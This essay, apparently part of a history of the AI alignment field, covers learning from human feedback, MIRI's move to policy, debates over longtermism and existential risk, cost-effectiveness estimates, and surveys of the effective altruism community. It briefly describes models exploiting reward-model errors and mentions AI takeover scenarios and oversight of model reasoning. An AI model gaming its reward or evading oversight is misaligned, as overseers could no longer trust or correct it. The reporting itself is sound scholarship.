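The most influential result of this shift was a way to train a machine to do things nobody can specify exactly. Few people could define a good backflip in terms of joint angles, but most can tell which of two attempts is better. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A second program learned from about 900 of these choices to predict which clips people would prefer, and the robot practised until that program gave it high scores.

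The second program is called a reward model. It gives each clip a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict people's choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores two points more, 88 per cent. Once the reward model is good enough, it can score millions of attempts that nobody has time to watch.

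But the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a system trained hard enough to score well on it will find its mistakes. When OpenAI researchers trained language models to write summaries this way, people liked the summaries better at first, but with too much training their ratings fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Yudkowsky, who was seldom impressed by work at AI companies, praised the researchers for realising that the method would break down and measuring when.

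In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI changed this in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to each of many other requests. Contractors ranked them, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
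3. The language model practised on further requests and adjusted itself to get higher scores from the reward model. A penalty for straying too far from what it had learned in the first step limited its chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This meant a company could offer a much better product with a much smaller model, and it showed alignment researchers that larger language models aren't necessarily better at doing what people ask.

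Christiano, Leike and their colleague Geoffrey Irving had seen human feedback as a first step towards "scalable oversight", ways to supervise machines whose work is too difficult for people to check. In Irving's proposal, two AI systems debate a question and a person decides which made the better case. Christiano's proposal combines many copies of an AI that imitates people into a more capable system. According to Ngo, the companies mostly did not take that next step. Anthropic increasingly handed the judging to AI models instead.

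### Running out of time

MIRI did not join the turn to language models. From 2017 it put most of its effort into its own engineering-heavy research, and by default it didn't publish the results because it feared helping others build more capable AI. In December 2020 Soares announced that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. By MIRI's account, it spent the next two years looking for better plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale and writing up its general views. It found no research plan it wanted to make its main focus.

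In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted governments to acquire the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. After GPT-4 and its predecessor, some MIRI staff also thought that world-destroying AI might need few or no further discoveries.

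Shorter timelines explain this change of agenda better than they explain any of the others. MIRI still thought that somebody had to solve alignment, and hoped to gain time for that work. Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further and concluded that people should first increase human intelligence and leave alignment to their more intelligent successors. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented publicly. She thought research was still MIRI's strength in the medium and long term, and that technical work on safety standards would persuade officials and company leaders better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

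A commenter on MIRI's announcement thought MIRI had given up too early. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them had similar intellectual backgrounds. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time, which Einstein then replaced within a few years. On this view, the lack of progress so far is weak evidence about the next ten years.

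People at AI companies have responded to the shortage of time by trying to get AI to do alignment research. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, described this plan in the discussion under *What just happened?*. In this plan, each generation of AI must not take over, and must be useful and trustworthy enough to help researchers make sure that the next generation meets the same two conditions. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close an AI is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. An AI that is good at alignment research will probably also be good at making AI more capable.

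Others think the remaining problem is smaller than it once looked. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes and people can still make the models misbehave.

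### What publication counts show

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh searched systematically for research on AI safety and sorted the resulting 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, by the risks and methods they dealt with. Much of the research concerned practical problems with existing systems, such as how to keep a system working when somebody tampers with its inputs and how to find out why it made a particular decision. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that people should stop treating AI safety as a synonym for work on existential risk.

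Their finding is good evidence that someone could contribute to the published field without any view about the far future. It is weaker evidence about the line of work that began with MIRI, because AI safety is a wider subject than alignment and a sample of mainly peer-reviewed papers leaves out much of the alignment literature. Christiano, for example, set out prosaic alignment in a blog post, and MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research. A count of topics also cannot show researchers' motives. A researcher who fears extinction and one who wants reliable delivery robots could both write a paper on tampering, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had encouraged both to do so.

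### Whether alignment research speeded up AI

Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, includes himself in his criticism. He writes that the field originally planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities. The effective altruists who joined later chose their research mainly by predicting its effects, which MIRI had not done. Ngo thinks this made them easy to fool, because the future could go so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the work they already want to do makes the world safer.

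His main evidence is what alignment researchers later built. At OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to make GPT-3 far larger than its predecessors, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, and argued that this ability would make models more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving and a colleague started work on the company's first large language model in 2020, and Irving then led the training of a chatbot using human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that a real chatbot needed this method.

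One common justification was the "overhang". If people hold back while computing power keeps getting cheaper, somebody may later use all of it at once and make a sudden, dangerous leap. Christiano argued on such grounds that some progress now would make later progress slower and steadier. Ngo answers that people concerned about safety have now found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which leaves little to slow progress later. Some of them also think that AI could soon improve very quickly through better software alone. If so, using the spare computing power early has brought that moment closer.

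Christiano has defended his work on human feedback by saying that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if it had been trained only to imitate good conversations. Ngo disagrees, citing a small InstructGPT model that outperformed one over a hundred times larger, which he believes was trained on good examples. But OpenAI's headline comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training, so it doesn't test Christiano's claim. OpenAI did find that, among models of the same size, adding feedback worked better than imitation alone, which gives Ngo some support, though much less than he supposes.

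Marks accepted many of the examples but not the verdict. He said he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano in his position, so he would have to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted the benefits counted too: present models could do a great deal of harm but mostly don't, they write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and they can help with work that has no checkable answer. He also thought it was good science to study a simple method such as human feedback before a complicated one such as debate, because otherwise nobody could tell what the complicated one had added.

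A different objection to alignment work at companies is about timing. Companies will eventually fix any fault that makes their products worse, so researchers who fix it early may do the world very little good. Years spent beforehand on problems that no company has a reason to solve would be worth more. The reply in the same discussion was that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it, but not so obvious that the world waits for a solution.

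Ngo concedes that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. Google, Facebook and many universities were also working on AI, and language models might have arrived a few years later without any alignment researchers being involved. He also grants that Christiano's predictions have held up well. AI has advanced more gradually than Yudkowsky expected and has come much closer to general AI without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. This supports Christiano's choice of which machines to study, but it doesn't show that his methods will keep a superintelligence under control.

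Ngo therefore puts more weight on honesty than on consequences. He complains that people set out to do one thing, did something close to the opposite, and rarely said so in public. He is well placed to report what they built and what reasons they gave, but he is less reliable on whether they believed those reasons, because he has to infer it from how convenient the reasons were. When a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised the work on summaries, Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that human feedback had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

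### Shorter timelines or better experiments

In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls encountering both causes of the turn on the same afternoon in late 2012, when he watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had just won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. He had thought general AI was at least a century away, but now it seemed more like a couple of decades, and he knew which kind of research group he had to join. This is consistent with the earlier *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023), where he wrote that before 2012 he didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime. However, both accounts date from after ChatGPT, and his 2015 email gives no forecast that could confirm them.

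In other cases, research agendas changed because of either short timelines or new opportunities for experiments, but not both. MIRI turned to policy because of short timelines, not because new experiments had become possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed experiments that engineers could run regardless of when they expected general AI to arrive. At DeepMind in 2018 and 2019, a few researchers were already using human feedback to teach characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions, while most of their colleagues doubted Leike's six-year forecast.

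Much of the field's later growth probably came from the arrival of capable language models. Krueger remembers interest surging from 2020, when it became obvious that models such as GPT-3 could do things that people struggled to get them to do. This suddenly made alignment useful, and most of the newcomers weren't seriously concerned about extinction. Anthropic's researchers gave a similar reason in their first paper, in 2021, writing that earlier alignment research had been narrow or speculative because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation".

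The researchers with the shortest timelines helped build the language models that other researchers then experimented on. Amodei, who expected general AI soon, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that he and his colleagues had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, so they decided to "just make the language models stronger".

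## What members say moves them

Neel Nanda works full-time on AI safety and expects it to account for most of the good he does in his life, but he doesn't really consider himself a longtermist. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), which he wrote soon after joining Anthropic, he said that he gives people alive now somewhat more weight than people in the near future, and much more than people in the distant future, and that he was vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. He thought these disagreements with other effective altruists had almost no bearing on what he should do, because he put the chance that AI causes human extinction in his lifetime at 10 to 20 per cent.

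Nanda also described day-to-day motives that a questionnaire about moral philosophy would not capture. He finds it hard to be motivated by a small chance of disaster, and easier to be motivated by intellectual satisfaction and the people around him. Spending time with effective altruists makes AI safety feel exciting and high-status to him.

Karnofsky, who was then helping to lead Open Philanthropy, gave a similar account on his blog Cold Takes. He cared about the risks from advanced AI mostly because he thought they were very large and very neglected, and he would have thought they deserved attention even on much lower estimates of how many people they might affect. He was less sure that anyone should work on them if the risks were tiny. He also had "very mixed feelings" about the idea that giving somebody a good life is as good as preventing a premature death. These views fit his 2016 published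 case for working on AI risk.

MacAskill, by contrast, wrote in 2022 that he preferred to promote longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He too thought most existential risk came from AI. All three therefore had reason to support alignment research, but only MacAskill gave future generations as his main reason.

### What the surveys asked

People who publish their reasons may not be typical. The largest regular source on everyone else is the EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs among effective altruists. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses. About 35 per cent of respondents called AI risks a top priority, and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty.

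Respondents also rated how much they agreed that, for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how our actions affect the very distant future. The average answer was neutral, but it is not very informative because the answers had two peaks, with one group tending to agree and another to disagree. The statement expresses strong longtermism, so some of those who disagreed may still hold a weaker form of longtermism.

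The survey first included that statement in 2022. Global poverty and AI risk were the highest-rated causes that year (Jamie E and Moss, 2024, *EA Survey*). By 2024 the rating for AI had risen further, while average agreement with the statement had fallen by about 0.1 on a five-point scale. Rising concern about AI therefore didn't depend on a rise in longtermism. The fall is too small to show that people were abandoning longtermism, especially as the two rounds may have reached different people.

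Within the 2024 sample, however, people who agreed with the statement about the long-term future tended to rate AI risks higher, and the link was stronger for AI than for other existential risks. When a reader asked why anyone would class AI as a longtermist cause when so many effective altruists expected it to matter within ten years, the survey team cited this correlation. The team added that people who rated AI highly also allocated almost twice as large a share of the movement's resources to longtermist causes.

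The second part of the reply is weak because the category on the form was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who feared dying in an AI disaster in 2035 had good reason to choose it. The correlation is better evidence, but it doesn't show which belief came first. Some people may worry about AI because they care about the far future, and others may have picked up both ideas from the same friends. Highly engaged respondents gave the longtermist category 38.9 per cent of resources, while less engaged respondents gave it 29.7 per cent.

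Few effective altruists are alignment researchers, so in 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, surveyed the two groups separately. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers. Most did not expect general AI within five years, though they thought their colleagues did. More than 60 per cent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They valued liberty more and compassion less than the effective altruists did.

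AE Studio also found that the researchers had very low discount rates, which it thought made sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers". But its questionnaire measured whether people would rather have a smaller sum of money soon or a larger one later, and someone can be patient about their own money without caring about people in the distant future.

AE Studio's results on longtermism come from its other sample, about 250 active effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. About a quarter of them agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45 per cent disagreed. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism.

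A member of the EA Survey team disputed this in the discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AI and biosecurity were the top priorities among the more than 500 EA Survey respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations. He thought the movement was divided, with its most engaged members leaning towards longtermist causes. AE Studio replied that its own respondents were almost all engaged too, but conceded that the EA Survey was a better guide to priorities because it was larger and included questions about resources. AE Studio had asked only how "promising" each cause was, so a respondent could call every cause promising.

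Neither team reported how many alignment researchers would do the same work if only people alive today mattered. The common account of the field's history depends on the answer, and for now the best evidence is individual testimony such as Nanda's. Nobody has collected answers from the same researchers over time either, so we can't measure whether their motives changed as their timelines shortened.

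### Longtermism or existential risk

Nanda wrote his post during an argument about how to explain the field to newcomers. In 2022 effective altruists were presenting more and more of their work as longtermism. FTX's founders had just set up the Future Fund, and MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book making the case for longtermism.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, thought it was a mistake in most settings to begin by persuading people that their descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do. Cotra's model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, so anyone under about 50 already had reason to fear that AI would kill them and everyone they knew. Nanda agreed, and thought a 1 per cent chance of extinction from AI within his lifetime, or a 0.1 per cent chance from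 engineered diseases, was enough to justify working on the problem.

Alexander looked for a case in which longtermists and careful short-termists would disagree. In his example, somebody can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each choice is worth 100 million lives. A short-termist would be indifferent, but a longtermist would choose to prevent the war. Alexander had to invent the guaranteed rescue to make the two choices equal, though. In practice, most longtermists he saw were trying to influence the next hundred years, as a thoughtful short-termist would.

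AI researcher Andrew Critch supported both Alexander and Nanda in comments collected on the page *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*. He and David Krueger had written a research agenda explicitly about "human existential safety" because he didn't want people to think of the danger as a distant concern they could put off. Critch described existential safety as a cause most people could understand and accept without joining effective altruism or adopting longtermism.

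In the first issue of their newsletter, *AI takeoff, longtermism vs. existential risk, and probability discounting*, van der Merwe and Stafforini (2022) pointed out that "existential risk", the proposed substitute, by definition means a risk to humanity's long-term potential. The phrase therefore places most of what matters in the far future, just as "longtermism" does. They suspected that Alexander might have meant only the risk of extinction.

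They are right about the definition. Under it, a disaster that killed almost everyone the listener knows wouldn't count if the survivors rebuilt. Nanda wrote that this difference matters to longtermists but that he personally cared less about it, because the collapse of civilisation seemed terrible enough to spend his life preventing.

MacAskill replied to Alexander that both ideas deserved promotion, but he was nervous about recruiting people to a means instead of a goal. If AI progress slowed over the next ten years, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might move on to something else. They might also ignore the possibility that people align AI successfully and then use it to lock in bad values permanently. He also worried that people who don't care about future generations might decide that aligned AI could give them "a digital immortality of bliss", judge the risk small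 by comparison, and try to speed AI up.

MacAskill worried that people might drift away if AI progress slowed, but it didn't slow, so that worry remains untested. His worry about impatience looks better founded since 2026, when Bostrom calculated that people who count only those now alive should accept a considerable risk to get superintelligence sooner.

### Whether counting only the living is enough

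Fear for people now alive is a reason to work on AI risk, but whether it is a reason to put AI risk *first* depends on what else the same money could do. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. GiveWell estimated in the early 2020s that good global health charities, such as those that hand out bednets against malaria, save a life for about $4,500. Saving 80 million lives at that price would cost $360 billion. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore prefer AI safety to bednets if it can lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point for less than that.

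Eli Lifland, the forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, attempted the comparison in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He started from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1 per cent. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years and that the 1 per cent was a fraction of Ord's 10 per cent risk, so the cut would be a tenth of a percentage point. The cost per life is then

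$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01) = $375

He made similar estimates for other causes, again leaving out everyone not yet born.

| Work | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Preventing existential risk from AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing existential risk from disease | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

On these numbers AI safety is twelve times better than global health, which seems to support Alexander. But Lifland treated the causes as roughly equal, because any of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The figure for animals also depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a person's. He concluded that someone who ignores future people can reasonably work on AI risk, but has no decisive reason to rank it first.

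A commenter who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours thought even this was too generous. The first billion dollars might achieve a great deal, but he expected people to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades, and guessed that by then extra money would do 10 to 100 times less good. That would raise Lifland's figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, so bednets could easily be the better buy. He thought that putting existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, which is still a lot, though far less than Bostrom's argument implies.

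Another commenter noticed that the calculation counts people who aren't alive yet. Ord's 10 per cent covers a century, during which nearly everyone now living will die of other causes. Most victims of an AI catastrophe in 2035 would be people alive today, but hardly any victims of one in 2110 would be. The case based on present people therefore grew stronger as general AI came to seem closer.

Alexander answered that ordinary people don't make decisions this way, and that someone choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't calculate the cost per life. He also thought Lifland had left out about a dozen awkward questions, such as whether the end of all animal suffering would count in favour of extinction.

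Alexander then conceded that his own longtermism, "such as it is", rested on the thought that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland noted that the original post hadn't mentioned this. The thought is close to Parfit's judgement about the war that kills everyone, and someone who cares only about the people the war would kill couldn't hold it. The far future was part of what convinced Alexander, although he wanted to keep it out of the pitch.

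### What a government should spend

Governments are usually willing to pay much more to save a life than GiveWell is. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley applied the standards that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war, they calculated that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

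They then estimated that a ten-year programme of precautions would cost less than $400 billion and assumed that it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of up to 9 billion. The benefit to Americans can be calculated in four steps.

1. Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
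2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes after ten years, a discount of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme passes the test even when benefits to foreigners are excluded. About 80 per cent of the years of life it would save belong to Americans alive in 2025, so $517 billion of the benefit remains even if future generations are excluded too. Shulman and Thornley consider their assumptions cautious. If the programme cuts risk by half a percentage point, and the calculation uses a more typical value for a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

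The 0.1-point figure is their judgement, not a measurement. They defend it by imagining many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claiming the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the programme would fail the test on their cautious assumptions.

Shulman and Thornley's programme is mainly about disease. Its itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. Most of the rest is for biodefence, including a network to look for new pathogens in waste water. The analysis therefore supports alignment research as a small part of a larger package, but doesn't show that it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

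Lifland had already objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that a donor shouldn't use a government's threshold because she can give wherever in the world her money does most good. The chapter's numbers support his objection. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. That is well below what the Department of Transportation would pay to save a life, but about 18 times GiveWell's cost. The AI part of the programme, at $10 billion, would match bednets if it lowered the risk by about 0.04 points. So American voters have good reason to want the whole programme even if they care only about themselves, but a donor who counts only people alive today might still buy bednets instead.

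Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't justify spending on what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods". Their main example is a refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. It fails the test because it would save hardly anyone now alive, although it might save humanity's whole future. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations might build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists to stay away from dangerous research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. Shulman and Thornley think the public would vote such a government out, and that longtermists should respect voters' wishes in any case. They would still let longtermists persuade people to contribute. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each for the sake of the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

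They also argue that longtermists would lose little by stopping there, because the best measures against existential risk already pass the test and later ones partly duplicate them. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease escapes, and a 10 per cent chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point. The logic is sound, but whether the loss is small depends on one's values. To a person who accepts Bostrom's estimates of future lives, even a quarter of a point is worth far more than anything the government could save by not pursuing it.

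The two outlooks can also weigh the same dangers differently. Ord put the risk of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the risk that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 per cent. If a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, and an AI catastrophe with a 10 per cent chance of happening would kill all 8 billion, the expected deaths are 250 million from war and 800 million from AI. Someone who counts deaths should then worry about AI roughly three times as much as about nuclear war, while someone who counts only the loss of humanity's potential should worry about it a hundred times as much.

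In the EA Survey, ratings of nuclear security have fallen since 2020 while ratings of AI have risen. Longtermists would rank AI above nuclear security, but so would anyone who had come to think that AI was more likely to kill them than a war.

### What the public hears

Advocates had reasons to stop talking about the far future, whatever they believed. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited early tests by Rethink Priorities in which educated members of the public responded similarly well to longtermism and existential risk. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When people judged how much the government should prepare for about ten different dangers, AI came last.

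In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, a set of studies on how people respond to different names and descriptions for this work. In one pilot, described in *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic risk reduction" more?*, about 1,200 people in Britain rated causes on a seven-point scale from strong dislike to strong liking. Across the studies, longtermism did consistently worse than the alternatives. People liked global catastrophic risk reduction fairly well, whether they saw the name, a description or both. They generally preferred specific causes such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness to broad ideas such as effective altruism or longtermism.

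The field's best-known public statement does not mention future generations. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. People could sign it without being longtermists, since extinction would kill everyone alive as well as end humanity's potential.

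According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Many of those who disagreed thought that other threats were more imminent, or that AI might become a threat later but wasn't one yet. About 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Their objections were mostly about probability and timing. Alexander had hoped for this, because he wanted critics to argue about whether everyone might soon die instead of about the year 30,000.

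In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on general AI. The next month Alexander and Lifland, who had argued over the question in 2022, published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others. In one of the scenario's endings AI takes over, which could alarm readers even if they have no view about distant generations.

These statements show that people in the field changed what they emphasised. They are poor evidence that their motives changed, because a committed longtermist who expected an AI takeover within a few years and had read Rethink Priorities' results would say much the same things as Nanda. Shorter timelines have made it harder for outsiders to tell longtermist motives from other ones.

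### Beyond survival

Some longtermists instead gave more attention to the far future. In 2025 Forethought, where MacAskill works, published *Better Futures*, a series of essays that presented the quality of the future as something to work on alongside humanity's survival. The reasoning follows from the concern MacAskill raised with Alexander in 2022, that people could solve alignment and still settle permanently for a future much worse than they might have had.

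That March, MacAskill had taken part in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion of the choice between the two aims. One contributor did not expect global catastrophic risks to take the world almost completely by surprise, but thought that much of the work on better futures would remain "extraordinarily neglected". The contributor's examples were making the best use of resources outside the solar system, and trying to ensure that a misaligned AI produces a somewhat better future even if it kills everyone.

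Neither project would obviously help anyone now alive, and the second assumes that all of them have died. Anyone who works on the second must care about what happens afterwards, so working on it is much clearer evidence of a longtermist motive than doing most alignment research. The contributor said interest in such projects was tiny and didn't expect society to put large resources into them even if the problems came to look pressing.

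## How outsiders describe the field: fieldwork and critical histories

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting people at academic and industry events who worried about AI's long-term dangers, and she noticed that they formed a tight cluster outside the mainstream. In 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was putting large sums into their work, Ahmed decided to find out how the group operated. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her co-authors why the research would matter if the community had dissolved a year later. FTX collapsed in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

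### How newcomers join and ideas spread

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call the AI safety community an "epistemic community", meaning people with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four ways it develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student still reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings, and one day notices that the same people now influence politicians and the press.

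A funder's figures suggest that many people take a similar path. In 2023 a team at Open Philanthropy asked people to list the four things that had most influenced their careers. They could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named university groups and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The team had an interest in showing that its funding was effective, but its figures support Ahmed's description of how the community recruits.

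In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, FTX's Future Fund published its own probability forecasts and offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved one of them to a stated threshold.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI ruins humanity's future, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| General AI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
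| General AI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The fund offered to pay people who proved it wrong, which closed groups don't usually do. But it also chose the questions, so a critic who thought discrimination was the main harm from AI had no estimate to dispute. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest the next year. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute, which the foundation made because it wanted challenges to its views.

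Yudkowsky complained that people who expected general AI late and thought ruin unlikely controlled the field's money before ChatGPT. He was referring to Open Philanthropy and Oxford, but the complaint also describes FTX's Future Fund rather well. The fund put the chance of ruin at 15 per cent if general AI arrived by 2070, and gave no more than a 60 per cent chance of general AI even by 2100. Its overall estimate of ruin from general AI built by 2070 was therefore below 9 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent Yudkowsky objected to.

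Ahmed also looked at who received the money. The Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching. She told Hendrix that the professors thought of the money as just another grant. She had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. A few such posts show that some members hid these links, but not how many did.

Some of Ahmed's conclusions go beyond these observations. According to the notes to a podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community, and that much of the urgency comes from American fear of China. Members do pass forecasts to one another, but that doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Fear of China may explain why politicians listen, but the founders' hurry in 2000 came from nanotechnology.

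Her method also has limits, because a researcher who studies a community's own forums and competitions will mostly find people in touch with one another and will miss anyone who works on alignment outside those venues. The study can show how ideas travel, but not how far the community caused the policies that resemble its ideas. It also describes the field at a time when effective altruists were funding much of it. Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s and call effective altruism and longtermism foundational to it, but neither had a name until years later.

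In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) takes up the observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its result, though nine discussed their own limitations. One person judged all ten papers, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

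Ahmed has no stake in the field's success, but she isn't a neutral observer. Her paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, described herself to Hendrix as part of something like the AI ethics community, whose members study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. She and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, gathered papers that had struggled to find a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative or too quick to generalise about people. He thought those reviewers were protecting their own community. A reader could equally worry that a friendly group of reviewers would miss places where the papers did generalise too quickly.

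### Whether long-term causes came late to effective altruism

When MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, many journalists wondered why a movement known for bednets had become so interested in AI. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that the movement's leaders had been interested in AI from the start. She distinguishes "public-facing" effective altruism, which was about poverty, from a "core" version for committed members, which was about existential risk and AI. In her account, the public-facing version attracted recruits and gave the movement credibility, and some of those recruits then moved on to the core version.

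Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them, including deleted pages that she recovered from web archives. She chose not to interview members because the Centre for Effective Altruism advises them on how to talk to outsiders, and she expected them to be less candid in interviews than on the forums. The writer Jasmine Sun, by contrast, goes to AI researchers' parties and talks to them off the record, according to Qureshi, who interviewed her. Sun can hear things that nobody would post, but readers can't check them as they can Gleiberman's sources.

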